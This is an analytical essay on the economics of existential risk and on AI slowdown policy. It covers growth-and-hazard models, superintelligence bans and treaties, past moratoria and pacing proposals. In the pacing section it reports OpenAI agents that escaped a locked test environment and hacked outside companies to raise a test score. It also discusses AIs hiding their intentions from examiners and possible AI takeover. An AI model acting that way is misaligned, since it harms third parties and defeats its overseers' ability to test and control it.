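Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the present hazard from an often-cited 2007 estimate and chose some of the other values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent figure is not a forecast. The gain's small size is more informative, because ten years at that hazard carry little risk whatever happens later.

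A permanent slowdown could do far more damage. With the simulation's parameter values, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if technology keeps growing faster than the fifth power of time. If technology grew as the fourth power of time, it would still advance forever, but the hazard would fall too slowly and catastrophe would be certain.

In the same model, people also spend more on safety when they are less impatient. Reducing their impatience has about the same effect as making them richer by a similar proportion.

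### When the danger comes from developing technology

Both of these models deal with state risk, and it's hardly surprising that leaving a dangerous state sooner is safer. Superintelligence is usually treated as a step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case by letting the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress, in proportion to $v^z$. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous but takes fewer years, so the risk of crossing a given stretch of technology is proportional to

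$$v^z \times \frac{1}{v} = v^{z-1}.$$

If safety policy stays the same, doubling the speed of progress cuts the risk by 29 percent when $z$ is 0.5, leaves it unchanged when $z$ is 1, and doubles it when $z$ is 2. A value of 1 means each experiment carries the same risk however many others are running, as the economist Chad Jones implicitly assumes in models of AI risk. $z$ would exceed 1 if experiments were more dangerous when run together, perhaps because the same few inspectors had to check them all.

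If all the danger comes from developing new technology, a complete stop ends it immediately, while slowing down only postpones later technologies. When $z$ is below 1, slowing down also makes each technology more dangerous to develop, so developing a dangerous technology slowly is worse than either developing it quickly or never developing it.

The real world presumably has both kinds of risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes a passage on this from the newer version of the paper. When faster progress makes development riskier, the safest speed can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

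A simple case shows how little that settles. Let $v = 1$ be today's speed, and suppose existing technology adds a hazard of $s$ a year while development adds $c_1v^2$. The risk of crossing a fixed stretch is then proportional to

$$\frac{s}{v} + c_1v, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad v^* = \sqrt{s/c_1}.$$

If $s$ and $c_1$ are both 0.1 percent, today's speed is the safest. If $c_1$ is instead 0.4 percent, the safest speed is half today's, and if it is 0.025 percent, twice today's. So we can know that the safest speed is above zero without knowing whether speeding up or slowing down would be safer. 2PM nevertheless concludes that slowing down usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the more guarded claim that the safest speed may be high, but this doesn't imply that it is higher than today's.

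Good policy strengthens the case for speed, because people have more reason to take precautions when progress is more dangerous. Once society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as $z$ is below $1 + \beta/(\gamma-1)$, where $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's $\beta$ of 2 and $\gamma$ of 1.5, this threshold is 5. Until society starts making such sacrifices, which is 25 years away in the simulation, the threshold is only 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the benefit, since it assumes that a single precaution covers every experiment under way. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not of safety equipment, which each laboratory has to have for itself.

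The choice between these versions makes a large difference for AI. Faster, Please argues that if a safe path to AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces exposure to the risk. This is right if the risk is 1 percent per year, in which case the total falls from 18 percent to 5 percent. If instead each step carries a 2 percent risk, the total is 18 percent at either speed. And if hurrying leaves less time for testing and raises the risk of each step to 4 percent, the total for the faster path is 34 percent.

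In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models AI as posing both kinds of hazard, one from using existing models and the other from training stronger ones. Slower progress prolongs exposure to the models already in use. It doesn't reduce the danger from training unless developers use the extra months for safety research, because that danger depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. A full pause, however, removes the danger from training for as long as the pause lasts.

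### What if safety doesn't speed up too?

Most people who want to delay AI think that safety improves with time and that AI is advancing too quickly for it to keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that acceleration can be disastrous if safety follows a timetable of its own. In their example, the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as $(1+t)^{-2}$ however fast technology moves:

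| How technology grows | Cumulative risk | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 37% |
| As $(1+t)^{0.5}$ | 2 | 14% |
| As $(1+t)^{1.5}$ | infinite | 0% |

Stagnation is the safest of these paths in this model because safety keeps improving without new technology. The first two models imply the opposite because protection depends on the level of technology, directly or through wealth. Preparation for superintelligence probably includes both kinds of protection. AI tools may speed up alignment research, but better AI doesn't make legislatures pass laws or governments trust each other much sooner.

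The models with safety spending also assume that a single planner weighs safety against consumption for everybody, but no such planner exists. A government that fears conquest may pay for dangerous weapons however rich its citizens are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

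In a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh argues that the chance of extinction depends on the balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Developers earn money or military advantage from capability, while much of the benefit of defence goes to their rivals, other countries and people not yet born. Successful prevention also wins few votes, because nobody sees the disasters it averts. Leigh reads the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* as showing that faster growth can either raise or lower the risk, depending on how it affects protection.

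Some evidence suggests that richer societies do more for safety. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true effort is much larger, since regulations also cost money and many precautions against smaller disasters also protect against the largest ones. Three hundred years ago people made no such effort, because they had hardly any concept of humanity destroying itself, but they also lacked the means to do it. The hazard will fall only if protection grows faster than the danger, and the spending figures can't show whether it will.

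### Is there a safe future to reach?

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit, and later Ord, have suggested that humanity is living through a uniquely dangerous period, often called the "time of perils", and that risk will be much lower afterwards if we survive. The case for hurrying depends on this claim, because getting through the period faster is only possible if it ends.

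Thorstad objects that supporters of the claim have mostly asserted it with little defence. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the claim, but still finds it unconvincing. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, the risk comes from consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from advances in technology. If so, a society could become willing to consume less without getting much safer.

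Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model so that technology raises the hazard directly, and they believe it now withstands the criticism. I think it does so only in part, and that the disagreement is now about what the model's exponents should be.

They still require $\beta$ to exceed $\alpha$, so that money can always reduce the danger faster than technology adds to it. Otherwise, people could avoid catastrophe only by cutting their consumption to nothing, and the speed of progress doesn't affect the outcome. Nobody has measured either exponent. Constant exponents also describe a danger that grows smoothly, so they are a poor model of a single invention that might kill everyone.

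A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thinking of advanced AI, suspects that the argument fails if the peak ahead is high enough. A higher peak weakens the case for crossing at all, but not the case for crossing quickly if humanity has to cross. If the cumulative risk of crossing were 2, humanity would have a 14 percent chance of survival, even if the world were perfectly safe afterward. Staying put at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would give better odds for the next 2,000 years.

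In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers the effect of moving every kind of progress forward by one year if no safe future exists. If something external fixes the date of humanity's end, such as the death of the sun, people trade a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the much higher final quality. If progress itself leads to the end, for instance through an invention that always proves fatal, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year and gains nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

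Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely and insists that his essay is not an argument against progress. But the essay does show an effect that the formula for $X$ leaves out. When catastrophe is certain in the long run, acceleration doesn't change whether it happens but can make it happen sooner. Suppose the annual hazard is 0.1 percent now and will rise permanently to 1 percent when technology reaches a certain level in 50 years. Humanity then has a 58 percent chance of surviving the next 100 years. If technology reaches that level in 25 years instead, the chance drops to 46 percent.

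### Delaying one technology

All the results in favour of speed concern technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people can often speed up or delay particular technologies, and that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace. A general slowdown takes humanity through the same series of conditions more slowly, whereas delaying one technology changes the series, because everything else has advanced further by the time it arrives.

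The effect of a delay depends on whether safety research continues. With the inputs used earlier for the timing rule, a step risk of 20 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, freezing all research for ten years, including safety research, raises the total risk from 20 to 20.8 percent. Delaying only superintelligence for ten years lowers the total to 13 percent if safety research continues to cut the step risk by 5 percent a year.

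Ord calls this kind of intervention differential progress. He argues that if advancing everything were bad overall but advancing some things were good, advancing the rest would be even worse than advancing everything. That could be a reason to delay some science and technology while encouraging better institutions. But delaying a technology could backfire, for example if it would have protected people from another one that keeps advancing. Trammell is now studying how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect catastrophic risk, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

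A restriction on superintelligence may not count as a slowdown in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. They include bans on risky production processes among the sacrifices that a rich society makes for safety, and they write that their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. One of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner. They favour measures against existential risk that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. A ban on training systems beyond a certain capability might meet that standard. A halt to all AI research would be less likely to meet it, because scientists in many other fields now rely on AI.

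If only a superintelligence could bring the remaining hazard close to zero, the objection to a permanent ban that came up with Binder's model still applies even if every other technology advances. But *Safe Stasis Fallacy* observes that people who agree that technological stasis is dangerous, and even that AI would solve problems, can still disagree about whether to accelerate, develop technologies selectively or shut AI development down.

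## Would a delay that ends only when safety is proven ever end?

None of the main proposals for a long delay literally requires proof that superintelligence is safe. Some would end the delay when scientists agree or when a government department has written its rules, and others have no stated end.

### What would have to happen first

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Hardin reproduces, sets two conditions for lifting a ban on development. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support going ahead. The signatories don't say who would judge whether these conditions are met. They also don't promise to support lifting the ban once the conditions are met, since the statement only rules out lifting it sooner.

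Public support may be the easier condition to meet. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. Someone who agrees with a conditional ban could well accept superintelligence once scientists consider it safe. Scientific consensus looks harder to reach because scientists' estimates of the danger differ widely.

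Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, without anyone having to show that alignment had improved. Developers would then submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

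The pause might formally end but continue in effect, because the bill also prohibits any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as having that ability. If regulators agreed, the best current models would stay illegal after the pause. The sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might make some of those models legal again, but nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to do AI research without also removing its ability to do other programming.

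"Permanent" here means that the law has no expiry date. A later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote. The current Congress seems unlikely to pass it, and Cappelletti (2026) gives it long odds in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public from the dangers of AI. If Congress couldn't agree on the safeguards, that moratorium would continue.

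Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has unlimited duration and no condition for ending. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction, so even a perfectly aligned system would be illegal if it had that capability. Member states would review the treaty every three years, and a majority of a 15-member council could raise the limits on training. But removing the ban would take an amendment, which any member state could block. A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other members could still attack its facilities if it later tried to build superintelligence.

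They do suggest a way to end the delay, though in their book rather than in the treaty: make people more intelligent, so that enhanced researchers could solve the problems that have defeated ordinary ones. This could be slow, because children born with genetic enhancements would need some 25 years to grow up and train, on top of the time it took to develop the enhancements. If the whole project took 40 years, at a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it would be safer than launching now at a 20 percent risk as long as the enhanced researchers and everyone else got the launch risk below about 16.7 percent, which is a modest reduction. Getting permission may be the larger obstacle, since many countries prohibit editing human embryos, and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, considers genetic enhancement even easier to ban than AI.

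Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have since suggested more definite conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that restrictions might end once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. It gives the likely wait as "potentially decades". The plan also makes its first condition harder to meet, because it prohibits training above $10^{24}$ operations, a limit that some models had already exceeded by 2025. Researchers would have to build their record on fairly weak systems, and sceptics could reasonably ask whether it applied to much stronger ones.

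### Why a pause might be hard to lift

In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world of little regulation. He used "advanced AI" to mean systems that could do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 an hour, a lower bar than superintelligence. His estimate includes restrictions that would eventually end, so it isn't the chance of a permanent ban.

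An AI could hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. So Barnett doubted that companies could prove one safe within decades, or perhaps centuries, without an extraordinary breakthrough in understanding how these systems work internally.

A temporary ban that ended only when safety was proven would continue by default, and people who wanted it for other reasons, who might include workers afraid for their jobs, would help to keep it. Someone who supported a pause only to allow time for alignment research could not count on deciding when it ended.

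Governments might also fear lifting the pause. If chips and methods kept improving during it, developers could use all the improvements at once when it ended, and the possible jump in capability would grow every year. Barnett expected officials to respond by extending the pause or lifting it very slowly. Lifting it slowly needn't be a failure, though, if inspectors already monitored the chips and could allow larger training runs a step at a time.

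Barnett noted that the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945, while the computation needed for a given result in computer vision had halved roughly every nine months. If both trends continued through a ban, training that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $6 ten years later. To enforce the ban, police would then have to watch ordinary computers as well as data centres.

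*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts much of this reasoning. It uses a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes $10^{24}$ operations to train, the agreement's upper limit, would take fewer than $10^{22}$, its reporting threshold, in just over four years. The agreement therefore also restricts research on better methods, which the paper considers feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The historical estimate predates AI systems that can do such research themselves. If those systems remain in use during a halt, the small number of skilled people will not be enough to show that the restriction is feasible.

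The first three steps of Barnett's argument suggest that people will keep a pause for too long, while the fourth suggests that they won't be able to keep it. Barnett saw this tension and thought either result counted against advocating an indefinite pause. But the two failures affect the risk of extinction very differently. Humanity remains exposed to the background risk if a ban holds, whereas a collapse ends the delay, possibly with the least cautious developer in the lead.

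### How earlier moratoria ended

Barnett supported the claim about extensions with a list of past moratoria. Their histories fit it only partly.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had proved the experiments safe by the next February, but a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of them, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as scientists gained experience.

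The US government's moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, lasted longer. Officials stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017, after the health department created a procedure for reviewing each proposal. Barnett counted this as a moratorium that ended quickly, though it lasted more than three years. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

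Barnett said that governments turned a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests into a lasting treaty in 1963. But the moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed within weeks, and the Soviet Union soon set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The treaty came from new negotiations after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It has lasted for 63 years partly because it allowed underground tests, so the signatories could keep developing weapons, and because they could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.

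Bans on human cloning have held since the late 1990s, when many countries passed them after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Cloning is still dangerous for the child, and few people want it. Embryo editing has more obvious uses, but restrictions on it have lasted too. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has attached a clause to its yearly spending bills that stops regulators from considering trials of edited embryos. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The ban would lapse if Congress stopped renewing it, so it is an example of a temporary restriction that lawmakers keep extending.

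Germany comes closest to what Barnett feared. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a plan to extend the lives of the country's nuclear plants and ordered the oldest ones to close for three months, but they never reopened. That summer parliament voted to close every plant by the end of 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis. But the moratorium returned the country to a policy that many voters already wanted. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to abandon nuclear power, and Merkel's government had weakened that law only months before Fukushima.

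In the two biological cases where work resumed, officials or scientists had replaced a blanket ban with a way of approving particular experiments. The bans that lasted were on things that few people wanted or that governments could replace, with underground tests or other sources of electricity. Advanced AI is different because companies, governments and ordinary users all want more of it. That should make a ban harder to keep than a ban on cloning, and the collapse of the test moratorium in 1961 may be a closer precedent. Still, the cases are few, and people chose them to illustrate arguments, so we can't use them to estimate how probable an endless AI ban is.

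Strict regulation could have the same effect as a ban. Barnett observed that building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, yet the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Alexander adds that Californians have almost stopped new housing construction without a police state, which people a century ago would have thought impossible. But both examples concern one country. Californians can't stop people from building houses in Texas, while an AI ban has to work nearly everywhere.

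### Does a long ban need a world state?

Barnett thought a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he was uncertain about this. Governments haven't managed to eliminate tax havens, even though most countries would benefit, because each country can gain by offering lower taxes than the rest. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more. Enforcing the ban might require wars to bring every country into the agreement and constant surveillance to keep them there. He also worried that the damage would outlast the ban, because people who had lived under global surveillance might keep the habits they had learned, just as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

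Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, so a pause could be worthwhile, and provide most of its benefits, without lasting indefinitely. Barnett answered that totalitarian government is quite possible, since about a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies and states have grown larger and more powerful over the past two centuries. That shows that many governments would be willing to watch their own citizens, but not that rival governments would submit to a common authority, as a world state would require.

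Alexander also finds the worry about world dictatorship silly. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, and people who dislike AI will stop supporting a ban when it threatens their laptops. In 2023, he entered drastic limits on computing into an online forecasting tool, and they delayed transformative AI only from 2040 to 2070. That forecast is now out of date, but the general point is that enforcement will probably fail before a ban becomes permanent. A thirty-year delay adds about 3 percentage points of extinction risk if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year.

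Supporters of a treaty think they can avoid both failure and tyranny. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it. Fear helped produce the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty. But leaders would have to stay afraid of superintelligence for decades while nothing visibly went wrong, and a government that came to believe it had solved alignment would have a strong reason to break the treaty.

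*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that monitoring chips and researchers creates opportunities for oppression, but argues that the present course is more dangerous. If a company builds an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and he would accept a police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. So he opposes a long pause largely because he thinks AI will probably turn out well. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, concluded afterwards that most of the disagreement came from different predictions rather than different values.

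The amount of surveillance needed also depends on how long the ban lasts. As long as the strongest models require thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres. If training became cheap, which is more likely after forty years than after five, they would have to watch much more of ordinary life. So Barnett's argument about police states applies mainly to bans that wait for something close to proof.

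### Proof or acceptable risk

Manheim replied to Barnett that a halt needn't be total. Researchers could keep working during a moratorium, and regulators could approve particular kinds of AI as experts concluded that they were safe. He compared this to banning nuclear bomb tests while allowing the laboratory work that improves power plants. Some restrictions on dangerous systems would be permanent, as restrictions on dangerous drugs are. Barnett objected to forbidding the technology altogether until the moratorium ended, but he would accept lasting rules of this sort if anyone knew how to write them.

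Regulators approve medicines and aeroplanes on evidence that the risk is low enough, not on proof that they can never kill anyone. The timing rule shows how much difference the same standard could make for superintelligence. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today, safety progress is 5 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The next table shows what happens if regulators allow a launch only when its risk has fallen to a chosen level.

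| Highest launch risk allowed | Wait | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (launch today) | none | 20% |
| 5% | 28 years | 7.6% |
| 2% | 46 years | 6.4% |
| 1% | 60 years | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 106 years | 10.1% |
| 1 in a million | 244 years | 21.7% |
| Zero | for ever | 100% eventually |

With these inputs, demanding near-certainty of safety leads to a higher total risk of extinction than launching today with a one-in-five risk. Regulators don't need to choose the standard precisely, because any launch risk between 1 and 5 percent gives nearly the same total. A strict standard adds risk only because the background hazard continues during the wait. If that hazard is only about 0.0012 percent a year, as the superforecasters estimate for the named causes of extinction, waiting 244 years for a launch with a one-in-a-million risk would bring the total down to about 0.3 percent. Someone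 with a low estimate of the background risk can therefore consistently ask for something close to proof.

The table assumes that regulators can measure the launch risk, which nobody knows how to do. This weakens the reply to Barnett. An AI that hides its intentions defeats a test for 2 percent risk as easily as an attempt to prove perfect safety, and regulators who can't tell a 2 percent risk from a 20 percent risk gain little from the looser standard. They might use a substitute for measuring the risk, such as a record of correctly predicting how each new generation of models will behave. But even a perfect record would cover only systems that were too weak to take over or had chosen not to.

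Regulators might also apply an acceptable-risk standard as though it required proof, because people blame them for disasters they allow but seldom for benefits they prevent. Alexander says regulation tends to err toward too much caution, and he thinks people who fear that AI will destroy the world should perhaps accept that. He seems right if this caution delays superintelligence by decades while the background risk of extinction is low.

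### A delay of unknown length

Extinction can't be undone, but a later generation can repeal a ban. Some advocates of delay see this as a reason to accept even an indefinite ban. The strength of that reason depends on how likely people are to lift the ban before something else kills them.

Suppose there is a constant chance $q$ each year that governments lift the ban, whether or not they've reached any particular standard of safety, and that a launch follows at once. With background hazard $d$, present launch risk $r_0$ and safety progress $k$, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

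$$S = \frac{q}{q+d} - \frac{r_0\,q}{q+d+k}.$$

The first term is the chance that the ban ends before humanity goes extinct. The second subtracts the chance that humanity survives the wait but the launch then kills everyone. With the same inputs as before, a ban that lasts 50 years on average ($q$ = 2 percent) gives a total risk of 10.4 percent, and one that lasts 200 years on average gives 18.5 percent. The total risk equals that of launching today when the ban lasts about 225 years on average.

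An indefinite delay can therefore be much safer than launching now, even if nobody knows when it will end. The oldest restriction in Barnett's list, the nuclear test treaty, is less than a third of 225 years old, so there is no direct evidence about whether modern bans last that long. The real result could be worse than the formula's because governments may be most likely to lift a ban when a rival is already breaking it, and a jump in capability afterwards would raise the launch risk. But they may instead wait for good news about alignment, which would lower the risk.

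Reversibility also requires that people be free to change their minds. A ban under ordinary democratic law meets this condition. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It meets it less well, because one member state could block an amendment that all the others wanted. Governments do leave such treaties, however. The draft's notes cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which also had unlimited duration and which the United States left in 2019. A ban would be much harder to reverse under a world state that had imprisoned everyone who favoured AI.

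### If the halt really were permanent

A permanent halt could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Bostrom has long counted permanent stagnation as one because humanity would lose most of what it might have achieved. It is less clear whether a ban on superintelligence alone would cause stagnation. If people could still cure diseases, settle other planets and perhaps enhance their own minds, they would lose much less than if all technological progress stopped. But someone who thinks most of those things require superintelligence will consider the ban catastrophic.

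A global police state that could never fall is a clearer case. Yet it might lower the risk of extinction, because the surveillance that stopped people from building AI could also stop them from making pathogens. Someone whose only aim is to prevent extinction might even welcome such a state, which is a good reason to have other aims too.

Philosophers' arguments for the longest delays omit the risk that humanity goes extinct while waiting. Bostrom calculated in "Astronomical Waste" that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His calculation includes the value lost by arriving late, but not this risk. Even at an annual extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, the likely upper limit for natural causes estimated from the record of the genus *Homo*, humanity would have only about a 0.001 percent chance of surviving 10 million years.

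Barnett did not think a permanent halt was particularly plausible, but even a small chance of one might outweigh the benefit of a short pause. With the inputs above, a ten-year delay that ends on time lowers the total risk from 20 to 13 percent. Suppose, however, that the delay might never end, and that the background hazard never falls, so that a permanent ban eventually leads to extinction, as in Binder's model. The pause then lowers the eventual risk only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 8 percent.

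Over the next century, however, humanity would face a lower risk of extinction if the pause became permanent (9.5 percent) than if it ended as planned (13 percent), because it would never run the risk of the launch. Someone who cares about extinction within a century therefore has no reason to fear that a pause will become permanent. For someone who regards both a permanent halt and a failed launch as existential catastrophes, the 8 percent limit is roughly right even if the background hazard later falls to zero.

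## Can a delay be limited in both risk and length?

Supporters of pacing hope to avoid both a reckless launch and an endless halt by slowing AI just enough for safety research to keep up. Some want to cap the risk that developers may create each month, and others want to slow AI for a limited time. Nobody can promise to limit both the risk and the length of the delay without knowing something about how productive safety research will be.

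### What the pacing proposals would slow

Staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" a week after an accident at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported. The blogger Willison says the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked only for help in preparing for a slowdown, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so supporters can claim benefits that a real policy wouldn't deliver.

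The nonprofit behind *AI 2040: Plan A* tried to supply the missing detail a week later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four rules that the US government could impose on American companies:

- Stop improving the strongest models for a while and use all computing power to serve customers.
- Spend at least 70 percent of computing power on customers and 25 percent on published safety research.
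- Use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research.
- Create no more than a 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group sees the first rule as a stopgap and the last as the best in principle but the hardest to carry out. The group would start slowing AI aggressively at about the point when AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030, though some members would start today. If only the United States slowed down, the delay could last about a year, because the group thinks China would need that long to catch up if American progress stopped. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again, even if AI were not yet safe.

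*Plan A* describes a much longer delay, in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and the 2040 date comes from its scenario, not from a treaty's expiry date. *Introducing Plan A* calls joint regulation with China the linchpin. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

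In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for a shorter delay. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that they can learn much from today's. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that escaped at OpenAI could take over the whole internet, and believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

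Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei suggests instead that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors, and that a government agency should be able to lengthen the wait. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, both well short of a year or two. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. If the company continues it, Lifland expects it to delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

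Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting research on AI capabilities to 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to arrange something more durable. Their disagreement with Amodei is largely about how much a year's delay would improve safety.

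### Why a risk ceiling can lead to an endless delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates how much a year of delay has to achieve. In the model, a developer divides growing computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A regulator promises a ceiling on the monthly hazard of irreversibly losing control of AI, and a deadline that limits how many months late AI may reach any level of capability. Greenblatt guesses that only about a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone, so the risk of extinction may be lower than the risk of losing control.

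Suppose the final model would have a monthly hazard of $h$ if nobody had done any safety research, and the ceiling is $c$. Gan measures safety knowledge, $S$, by the protection it gives, so that it multiplies the hazard by $e^{-S}$. The final model meets the ceiling only if

$$h e^{-S} \le c, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad S \ge \ln\frac{h}{c}.$$

Let $m$ be the most knowledge that researchers could add in a month if safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, and let $a$ be its actual productivity as a fraction of that. Reaching the required knowledge then takes at least

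$$T_{\min} = \frac{\ln(h/c)}{a\,m} \text{ months}.$$

Halving the productivity of safety research doubles the minimum time, and as productivity approaches zero the time grows without limit. This makes the worry about indefinite delay precise. A delay can become endless even if regulators don't demand proof of safety, because any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard has this effect if safety research achieves little enough. Pausing or reordering the work doesn't help, because the developer still needs the same amount of knowledge.

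Gan's numerical scenario takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and humanity has a 75 percent chance of losing control along the way. The deadline allows 12 more months, for a total of 30. The ceiling on risk is about 4.9 percent a month for three companies combined.

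Without safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling and would make catastrophe about 94 percent likely within a month. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling takes nearly six halvings, and each halving takes 2.9 months if developers devote all their computing power to safety. They therefore need at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month limit. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no policy can meet both limits. The minimum is 34 months at half the assumed productivity and over 14 years at a tenth.

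The assumed productivity of safety research is high. With 5 percent of computing power going to safety, research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard every month, or about 64 percent a year, whereas most of the earlier examples of the timing rule used 5 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, the minimum wait under Gan's ceiling would be about 29 years, even if developers devoted all their computing power to safety.

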